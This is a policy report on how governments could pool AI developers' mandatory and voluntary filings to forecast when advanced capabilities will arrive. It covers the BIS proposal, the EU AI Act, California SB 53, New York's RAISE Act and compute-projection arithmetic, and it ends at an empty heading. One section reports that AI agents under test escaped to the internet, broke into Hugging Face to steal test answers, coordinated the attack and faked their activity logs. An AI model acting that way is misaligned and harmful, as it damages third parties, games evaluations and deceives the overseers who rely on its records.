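# Using AI developers' reports to government to forecast when advanced capabilities will arrive

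## What early warning from developers' reports means

Companies that build advanced AI models tell governments how much computing power went into training, how the models did in tests, and how customers use them. Some of this reporting is required by law, and companies do the rest under agreements or by choice. A developer report, or filing, is any information that reaches a government body in this way. Early warning from developers' reports means pooling the filings of many companies and following them over time to estimate how soon AI systems will gain some major capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. The aim is lead time, the interval between a warning and the arrival of the capability.

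### One filing, two uses

Suppose a developer files a report on a new model that it hopes to release. The report contains the size of the training run, the results of some safety tests and the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. On software tasks the horizon is 20 hours. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

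An official deciding whether a company may release a model wants to know what that model could do in the hands of the people who will get it. The official therefore needs details about how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, whether the safeguards hold, and who will have access. Information about last year's models or a rival's models adds little to this decision.

A colleague has to estimate when any developer will reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The new model is one data point for that estimate. The colleague also needs the same measurement for earlier models and for competitors' models, the date of each, some assurance that the companies measured in the same way, and some idea of the training runs now planned. The safeguards hardly matter here, because they limit what users can get out of a model without affecting what developers know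 how to build.

The two officials can also tolerate different errors. If horizons double every four months, going from 20 hours to 160 takes three doublings, or a year. (In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the target divided by the present level.) If the tests overstated the model's ability and its true horizon is 10 hours, the forecast moves by one doubling, from 12 months to 16, and most of next year's plans still hold. But if the release rule requires extra safeguards above 16 hours, the same error changes whether the model needs them. A mistake about the trend does more harm to the forecast. If horizons double every six months instead of four, the wait becomes 18 months. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a test that overstates every model by the same factor, but has much more trouble with a test that companies keep changing.

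The forecast informs slower decisions than the release ruling, which approves a model, rejects it or sets conditions. These decisions include how many specialists an agency should hire, whether to request the money in this budget or the next, which hospital computer systems to repair first, and when to open talks with other governments. Officials have to begin much of this work before the model that would justify it exists.

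### Measures and indicators

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. It is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a survey of ways the UK government could monitor AI, warns that high scores may not carry over to other tasks if the training data included test questions. A score also doesn't show how the developer achieved it. The time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, but it is measured in hours of human work, a unit that a budget official can picture and that puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

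All of these can serve as indicators, which are observable quantities whose movement makes one future more likely than another. The word comes from military intelligence. *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which the US government analyst Cynthia Grabo wrote in the early 1970s as a classified manual, distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take before an attack and list in advance. An indication is information that the step is under way. For AI, the list would include "a developer starts a training run ten times larger than any before", and a filing about such a run would be the indication. Writing the list first makes it harder for officials to decide afterwards that whatever information arrived was significant.

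A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, suggested that inputs such as compute, data and funding may sometimes signal important progress earlier than test scores or monitoring released products would. This earlier warning is less specific. An official who learns of a very large training run can infer that a more capable model is probably coming, but not which capability it will have.

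Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. Test results for an unreleased model lag the capability's first appearance in the laboratory, but they lead the model's release, and they lead its wide use by much more.

### What counts as arrival

A forecast of when a capability will "arrive" has to specify both the capability and the stage of development or use it will have reached. "AI will be able to run cyberattacks by 2028" describes the capability too vaguely and omits the stage. "By 2028 some model will complete, unaided, half of a fixed set of intrusions into defended networks" names a capability that people can check, but leaves open whether the model will be in a laboratory, on sale, or used by thousands of criminals.

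*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, shows how much the stage can matter. Its framework allows for surprise in a technology's emergence, its timing, its applications and how fast it spreads. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated, and that first working example was most of what mattered to other governments. Electric light took almost 70 years after Edison developed his bulb to reach most American households, so the first working bulb was close to irrelevant to them.

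AI capabilities can matter at any stage from the laboratory to wide use. A government worried that spies will steal a model, or that a company will use it internally to speed up its own research, needs a forecast of when the capability will first exist in the laboratory. Those who defend hospitals and power grids care more about when it will be released, and a labour ministry cares more about when it will be widely used. One trend line can't serve all of them without an estimate of the delay between stages.

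### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence analysts have long distinguished tactical from strategic warning. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) defines tactical warning as warning that comes when an attack is under way or so close that the forces can't be called back. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Jack Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguished the two by the decisions they support. Tactical warning concerns the target, time and method of a specific incident, and the aim is to block it. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger, rests largely on inference, and helps officials decide how to prepare. For example, householders can buy better locks if they learn that burglaries are rising, even if they can't know which night a burglar will come.

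Strategic warning need not include a date. Grabo thought timing was the hardest part of the job and, in *Strategic Warning*, gave the example of the Japanese army in Manchuria in 1945. The army watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months and correctly judged that they would attack and would be ready at any time after 1 August. It still had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8 August. Large troop movements take weeks and are hard to hide, whereas the last orders take hours and leave few traces. Commanders also change their minds. Of 162 planned attack dates in a study that Grabo cites, about 44 per cent were postponed and about 5 per cent were brought forward.

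Part of this carries over to AI. Data centres and big training runs take months to prepare, so officials can learn of them well ahead, while a model may first pass some test with little notice. But Grabo is pessimistic about forecasting dates largely because commanders can move them, and developers have less control over when a capability first appears in the laboratory. That depends on compute, methods and effort, and if those grow steadily, forecasters can extrapolate from them. A company does choose its release date, and can move it about as easily as a general can move an attack. A capability's first appearance in the laboratory should therefore be easier to forecast than its release, provided that filings cover what happens there.

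Davis also held that warning should aim to limit damage, and that predictive accuracy is only a means to that end. On that view, a forecast that misses by a year may still have been a good one if it led a government to build its defences in time, while a correct forecast has failed if it changes nothing. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) examined several victims of attack who had been warned correctly but to no effect. Stalin, for example, had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941, but believed he could avert it by holding back from "provocative" defensive measures.

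A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) recommends phasing out the terms "strategic" and "tactical" warning, on the grounds that they are insufficient in practice and may cause misunderstanding, and treating warning instead as a mission, a communication and a mindset. The criticism is fair where people argue over which term fits a given message, and Grabo conceded that strategic warning had no single accepted definition. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a trend across the whole field and an alarm about one model require different data and reach different people.

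### How the proposal developed

In 2021, Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments continuously measure the whole field of AI using mostly public material: counts of research papers, benchmark results, compute figures published in papers, and tests of products on the market. They did not ask developers to file reports. In a footnote, they said governments would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could expect, though some security monitoring might involve confidential exchanges with industry. One question they wanted the system to answer was which applications might become possible within two to five years. Early warning was the last of the six uses they described.

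Public information then became scarcer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the training compute and the design, citing competition and safety. That year Mulani and Whittlestone went much further than the 2021 paper in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They called for leading companies to send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a UK government unit. Each report would give the compute in FLOP, the training time, the number, type and location of the chips, and the results of every evaluation the company had run. Companies would ideally send the first report at least a month before training, then fuller versions as the model progressed. Officials could use the compute figures to forecast future capabilities and judge how fast to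 put policies in place.

The UK government had just obtained pledges of early access to models from three companies, and Mulani and Whittlestone explained why access could not replace reporting. Officials could not run some of the companies' tests themselves, and could not learn certain facts, such as the compute used, from using a model. They would also get access only after training had finished, which seems the most important objection for forecasting. Mulani and Whittlestone also expected that the lag between developing a capability and announcing it might grow as companies added safety checks before release, which would leave anyone who watched only releases further behind. Their scheme was voluntary and small, with a policy manager and two experts, and they gave no method for predicting dates from compute figures.

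A month or so later the Ada Lovelace Institute compared existing trackers. One was a database of more than 500 models kept by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The institute found it useful for comparison but backward-looking, because it relied on what developers chose to publish and would miss unreleased models. A government could do better, since companies might trust it with commercial secrets and it could compel them to share information if they did not. The institute recommended that the UK immediately ask leading laboratories to report when they begin large training runs.

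By 2024, a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sorting the information by recipient. Developers would share test results and accounts of safety incidents with governments, other participating developers and independent experts. They would share usage statistics and details of current and upcoming training runs only with governments. The information reserved for governments bears most on timing, but forecasting is not one of the scheme's three stated goals. The closest goal is to give regulators enough visibility to respond to trends and get ahead of new risks.

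None of these proposals includes a test of whether officials with developers' reports would have predicted past advances better than outsiders without them. The case for forecasting rested on the argument that compute and capability had risen together, and that companies knew their own compute plans in advance while governments did not.

### Warning of a capability already found

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) also used the phrase "early warning system", but for something closer to tactical warning. Its plan is modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as a company's own tester, discovers that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as find and exploit weaknesses in industrial control software. The finder tells a coordinating office in government, which passes noteworthy reports to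 "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act, so that they can prepare before the public learns of the capability. This warning comes after somebody has found the capability, whereas a forecast is meant to come before the capability exists.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a policy memo on the same plan, estimates that the coordinating office would cost $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. The memo compares the office to a fire alarm that would cope best with large, sudden jumps in capability. Forecasts from past trends are most likely to fail in those cases, so a government would have reason to want both the office and the forecasts. According to the memo, the office could move to continuous monitoring that tracks gradual improvements if the evidence of danger grew.

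That change would require different reports. O'Brien and colleagues list insight into how capabilities will develop as a side benefit of their scheme, but a coordinator who forwards only the noteworthy findings ends up with a record of successes. To measure a trend, a forecaster also needs results from earlier models that failed the same tasks.

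## What developers must report and which items bear on timing

To use a filing, a forecaster needs to know whether it describes plans or past events, how often it is submitted, which office receives it, and whether answers from different companies are comparable. Lawmakers wrote most of the current rules to manage catastrophic risk, and nearly all the items fall short as forecasting data in at least one of these respects. The best design came from a US agency in 2024 but never took effect.

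### The 2024 Commerce Department proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to known developers on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024).

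Companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and the acquisition or construction of any large computing cluster. BIS defined such a cluster as machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that maximum, a cluster at the threshold would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. BIS would therefore have learned from cluster reports which companies could train a reportable model, perhaps before they had settled on a training plan.

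Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each had to include anything planned for the next six months. Because these windows overlapped, BIS would first have heard of a planned run three to six months before it started, assuming the company had decided on it by then. If the run took 100 days, BIS would have heard roughly six to nine months before the model existed.

The notice would have contained little. Companies did not have to state the size of a run at that stage, so one planning slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could have sent much the same email as one planning a hundred times as many. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days, with a further 14 days to complete a partial answer and seven to clarify one. The questions had to cover current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights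 (the numbers that training produces), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. How much a forecaster could have learned depended on how BIS wrote those questions, though it could at least have asked every company the same ones.

Some of the training runs that companies reported planning would not have gone ahead. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of planned runs they postpone or cancel. Comparing a few years of quarterly notices with the runs that took place would have shown the share.

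The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know how many US companies could build such models, whether arms makers could rely on them, and what adversaries might do with them. But in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Kendler, an official, described "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", which is close to early warning. The reporting burden looked modest, since BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey.

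President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction behind the rule, and the quarterly notices never became compulsory. The pilot survey remains the only completed round. By law its answers are confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders can't check what the government learned about respondents' plans.

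### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's duties start at a lower computing threshold. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the California law, contrasts the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the EU's 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". If a developer's largest training runs grow fourfold a year, it will pass the European threshold about 20 months before the American one, which would give the EU earlier warning.

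Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they allot computing power in advance. The notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training, which makes it one of the few forward-looking items now in force. But a company files it only once for each model, and it does not cover the next model or new data centres.

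The documentation duty is retrospective but provides better numbers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep a technical file that includes the training compute, training time and energy used, plus evaluation results for systemic-risk models. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can ask for the file. Commission guidance counts models as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations of training compute, so the files could show a trend over several orders of magnitude. Many open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt and would be missing. To build such a series, the AI Office would have to request files from all the companies repeatedly.

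Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to estimating when their models will reach the next risk tier. This is the only explicit request for a forecast in any of these regimes. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The reports it requires do not have to include a compute figure or a plan for future training.

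The most promising item for timing is a summary that large developers send to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), every three months by default. It covers any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company, including models the public can't access. Officials could therefore learn of a capability before its release. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal for filing the summaries.

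These reports have serious weaknesses as data. A developer may replace the quarterly schedule with "another reasonable schedule" of its own choosing. The law sets no format, and each company defines its own capability thresholds for assessing its models. An official could perhaps follow one company from quarter to quarter if its methods stayed the same, but comparing two companies would be guesswork.

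The other filings mostly cover what has already happened. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a transparency report that gives the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also include a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger.

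From January 2027 the emergency office must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor. The report will cover only critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated, so it will not provide the pooled series a forecaster wants. It will not include the quarterly summaries of internal use, and the law does not expressly let the office pass those summaries to the federal government.

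Companies may not be filing at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (San Francisco news site Mission Local, 2026).

California may later require developers to report more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. By January 2027 a state department must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. In September 2026 the governor ordered agencies to prepare recommendations on expanded incident reporting and embedded auditors (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November,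 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Embedded auditors could see training plans that no filing now contains, if the state gave them that task.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties resemble California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish frameworks, and all frontier developers must provide transparency and incident reports.

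New York also requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years, which is far too infrequent for forecasting. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold between statements. Another clause could matter more. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes it as letting the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" for safety and transparency. A regulator might be able to use it to require quarterly compute figures without a new law, although developers would probably contest how much the clause allows.

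Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the three states impose similar duties, a forecaster gets roughly the same information from each, and having all three adds little about when a capability will arrive.

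### Bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require large developers to register with that official. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, "large" means $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. These companies would report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and pay for an annual audit. The very largest would also have to give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time.

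The bill's main advantage for forecasting timing is that one federal office would receive reports that now go to separate states. The reports would contain much the same information as California's, and the summary mentions no requirement to report training plans or compute totals. The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If the bill passed in this form, the state reports could end soon after they began, and New York might lose its power to ask for more information.

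The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, bears more directly on timing. It would require companies to report when a model they use only internally has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The bill mentions effects that could "significantly compress timelines for the development or deployment of more capable systems". Such a report would come after the capability had appeared, so it would be an alarm of the kind O'Brien and colleagues proposed. It would still help forecasters, because a model that speeds up research is a reason to expect later capabilities sooner than past trends imply. Much would depend on how companies interpreted "materially".

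In September 2026, Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford announced a separate disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Another Senate draft from that month would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

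According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a House bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require companies to disclose the computing power used to train and run a model. This is the most explicit request for compute figures in any of these American measures, and it concerns models that already exist. All these measures are still bills or drafts, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

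### The items side by side

The table lists the items that bear most on timing, with some others for comparison.

| Regime and item | Looks forward or back | How often | Who receives it | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal (never final): planned training runs and clusters | Forward, six months | Quarterly | BIS | Yes, but only as above or below a threshold |
| BIS proposal: answers to follow-up questions | Both | Within 30 days of the questions | BIS | Yes, if BIS asked everyone the same things |
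| EU AI Act (in force): notice that a model meets or will meet 10²⁵ operations | Forward, if sent before training ends | Once per model | European Commission | Yes, but only as above or below a threshold |
| EU AI Act: technical file | Back | On request | AI Office | Compute largely, test results less so |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary): estimate of when the next risk tier will be reached | Forward | As part of the company's safety framework | AI Office | No, each company defines its tiers |
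| California SB 53 (in force): summary of internal-use risk | Mostly present | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No common format |
| California SB 53: transparency report | Back | At each release | The public | Partly |
| California SB 53: incident report | Back | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | One definition, few cases |
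| California SB 53: the state's own report | Back | Yearly from 2027 | Legislature and governor | No, anonymised |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027): disclosure statement | Mostly present | Every two years | Department of Financial Services | Depends on the department's rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): summary of internal-use risk | Mostly present | Periodically | Commerce Department | Depends on the department's rules |
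| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill): report that an internal model can speed up AI research | Back | When it happens | Federal government | Doubtful, since "materially" is vague |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill): compute used | Back | Per model | The public, under FTC rules | Depends on how the FTC defines compute |

The amount of training compute a developer reports depends on what the rule counts. The BIS proposal applied to a single training run. California's law counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

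Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training, 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ on generating data. BIS might have counted two separate runs, each too small to report. California would count 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above its threshold, and the EU would count 1.4 × 10²⁶. A forecaster who joined these series without adjusting them would mistake differences in definition for growth or a lack of it.

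### What the law leaves out

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asked what outsiders would need to know to judge how far AI companies have automated their own research and how much that is speeding up progress. It identified five categories of information and found that companies had no duty to disclose the vast majority of it.

Two of them concern measurements, including how well internal models do on long or messy tasks, how capability rises with the resources used, and how models score on the component skills of AI research, from debugging code to choosing which experiments to run.

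Another category, the most useful of the five for forecasting, covers each company's own activities. Companies would report how their research staffing and use of AI in research change over time, how often people review the work they delegate to models, and how they divide computing power among training, experiments and serving customers. They would also report progress in effective compute, broken down by cause. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Finally, they would report the gap in test scores between their internal and released models. A forecaster could use repeated measurements of that gap to estimate how long a capability stays inside a company before customers get it.

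American law requires very little public disclosure in any of these three categories. It requires more on risk management and incidents, which California and New York partly cover. The remaining category is documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntarily. Legislators were trying to prevent accidents, so the law requires the most disclosure of the information that is least useful for predicting dates.

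IFP nevertheless recommends that companies publish the measurements and activity figures voluntarily, and opposes a legal mandate for them. It argues that publication would let outside experts model the trends and would revive an earlier industry practice. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed work in 2022 on how capability grows with compute and data. IFP considers the risk of helping competitors or China manageable, since most leading developers in the US and China probably know the general technical facts already. It would not have companies publish the most sensitive breakthroughs. It thinks mandates should focus on risk management, and it wants all its proposals to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

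Most of this is an argument for publishing the figures, and IFP gives little reason for leaving the choice to the companies. They stopped publishing such details partly for competitive reasons, and the competition has not eased. IFP proposes that employees press their managers and that industry bodies encourage new norms. That might produce a good deal of information, but a forecaster needs the same figure every quarter, even when it embarrasses the company, and voluntary publication is poorly suited to providing it. The worry about misuse is a stronger objection to a licensing system than to a form with ten numbers on it.

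IFP also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the Commerce Department, place staff inside the leading companies, where they could follow research projects and internal deployments directly. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposed legislation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

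### Who and what falls outside

A well-designed form doesn't help if developers aren't required to report the event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a software flaw, used it to get onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

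A state official told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of that conclusion follows from how the law defines a reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if the danger is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the faked logs look rather like that. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A cybersecurity test is arguably not designed to elicit deception, so another official might have read the clause differently.

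This omission matters to forecasters because software agents had broken into a real company without a person directing them, which is close to the capability that early warning is supposed to anticipate. A forecaster relying on California's mandatory incident reports would have had no record of it. According to Mission Local, later incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law, as did an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

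Europe did somewhat better. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, although EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses may be more useful than disasters for forecasting timing, because they are more common and tend to happen earlier. The FRONTIER Act might also have covered this breach, because Trahan's summary lists "loss of control" without mentioning injury.

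The thresholds leave other gaps. A company with a huge training run but little revenue, because it has no product, is exempt from California's quarterly summaries and could also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so later versions of a dangerous model may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold just as they become cheap enough to spread. That would weaken forecasts of when many people will have a capability, but have little effect on forecasts of when it will first exist. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds by rule, which would spare small companies but could widen this gap.

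Foreign developers are the hardest to cover. The BIS proposal would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere if they put a model on the European market. But a Chinese laboratory that trains a model in China for its own use, or for Chinese customers, has no reason to report under any of these measures.

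IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies collect more information on Chinese AI companies and look for signs that their work is becoming dangerous. Filings could still show when American companies are likely to reach a capability. If a Chinese company is going to reach it first, the warning will have to come from intelligence or the company's publications.

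## Forecasting from compute reports

A planned computing cluster is often the earliest sign a developer could report of a new model. To predict from the plan when a capability will arrive, a forecaster first works out how large a training run the cluster allows and when the run would finish, which is mostly arithmetic. The forecaster then has to estimate what a model trained with that much compute could do, which is much harder.

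### From a cluster to a training run

The formula for the size of a run is:

training compute = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Chips don't sustain their peak speed through a long training run, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and breakdowns interrupt the work. A cluster at the BIS threshold, with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second if it achieves 40 per cent of its peak. At that rate, it reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

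Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20 to 60 per cent for the share of the peak, drawn from past runs. Over that range, the 90-day run could total between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, this threefold difference equals about eight months of growth. With the training run reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, officials could remove most of this uncertainty by calculating the share a company had achieved before and applying it to its next cluster.

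A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. If a form requests "operations per second" without specifying the precision, developers could report either of two figures for the same building, one double the other.

Suppose a company reports that its cluster will open on 1 March 2027 and that a 90-day run will start the same day. The run ends on 30 May, and further training and safety tests follow. Epoch AI found that, over four generations of Nvidia chips, an average of ten months passed between a chip becoming available and the publication of models trained on it. Installing the chips takes some of that time, so a forecaster might guess that the model will be released in the second half of 2027.

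The company may also use the cluster to serve customers, try out hundreds of small experiments, or complete four 90-day training runs in a year instead of a single long run. A report about a cluster therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and the forecaster needs the company's training plans to estimate the actual size.

### Adding up several companies' plans

With reports from several companies, a forecaster can estimate the largest training run of the coming year and the number of models above some compute threshold. In this invented example, each company plans one 90-day training run at 40 per cent of peak.

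| Company | Peak operations a second | Size of the run | Chance it goes ahead this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 90% |
| B | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 80% |
| C | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 60% |

The expected number of models above 10²⁶ is 2.3, the sum of the chances. Above 10²⁷ it is 0.6, because only company C plans a run that big. C's run has a 60 per cent chance of being the year's largest. If the companies' decisions are independent, there is a 32 per cent chance that C's run does not go ahead and B's is the largest.

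The decisions won't be independent, since a chip shortage or a fall in investment would delay all three runs. The expected number of runs is still 2.3, but a forecaster who treats the decisions as independent will put the chance that no run goes ahead at under 1 per cent, which is probably too low.

Epoch AI had no filings and started from spending. It projected the size of the largest training run from annual growth of about 3 times in investment, 1.3 times in computing speed per dollar and 1.13 times in the length of runs. Together these multiply to about 4.4 times a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6 that Epoch AI used. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models and counted how many would pass each threshold.

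In the median scenario, about 10 notable models would have used more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gave 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, while an aggressive one gave 80 and 528. The first model above 10²⁸ operations would arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. It used data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, and the predictions were off by an average of 5 models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These results are encouraging, but the test used a simpler version of the method that extended the compute trend directly, without the investment figures.

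### How the projections have fared

The median projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 now looks too high, although outsiders can't count the models properly. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most".

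The total number of models has also fallen short of Epoch AI's median scenario, which assumed that the number of notable models with known compute would grow by 18 per cent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that uses Epoch AI's data, counted 95 notable models in 2025, fewer than the year before. The shortfall may shrink, because Epoch AI often adds models to its data long after their release.

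McCandlish's statement also bears on whether the size of training runs can be inferred from the size of clusters. Epoch AI had estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2026 model just below 10²⁶ would have used less than three times as much compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 25 times as much after two years. Yet Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic's training runs were growing as fast as its data centres would have greatly overestimated the compute used to train most of its models.

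### Scaling laws and effective compute

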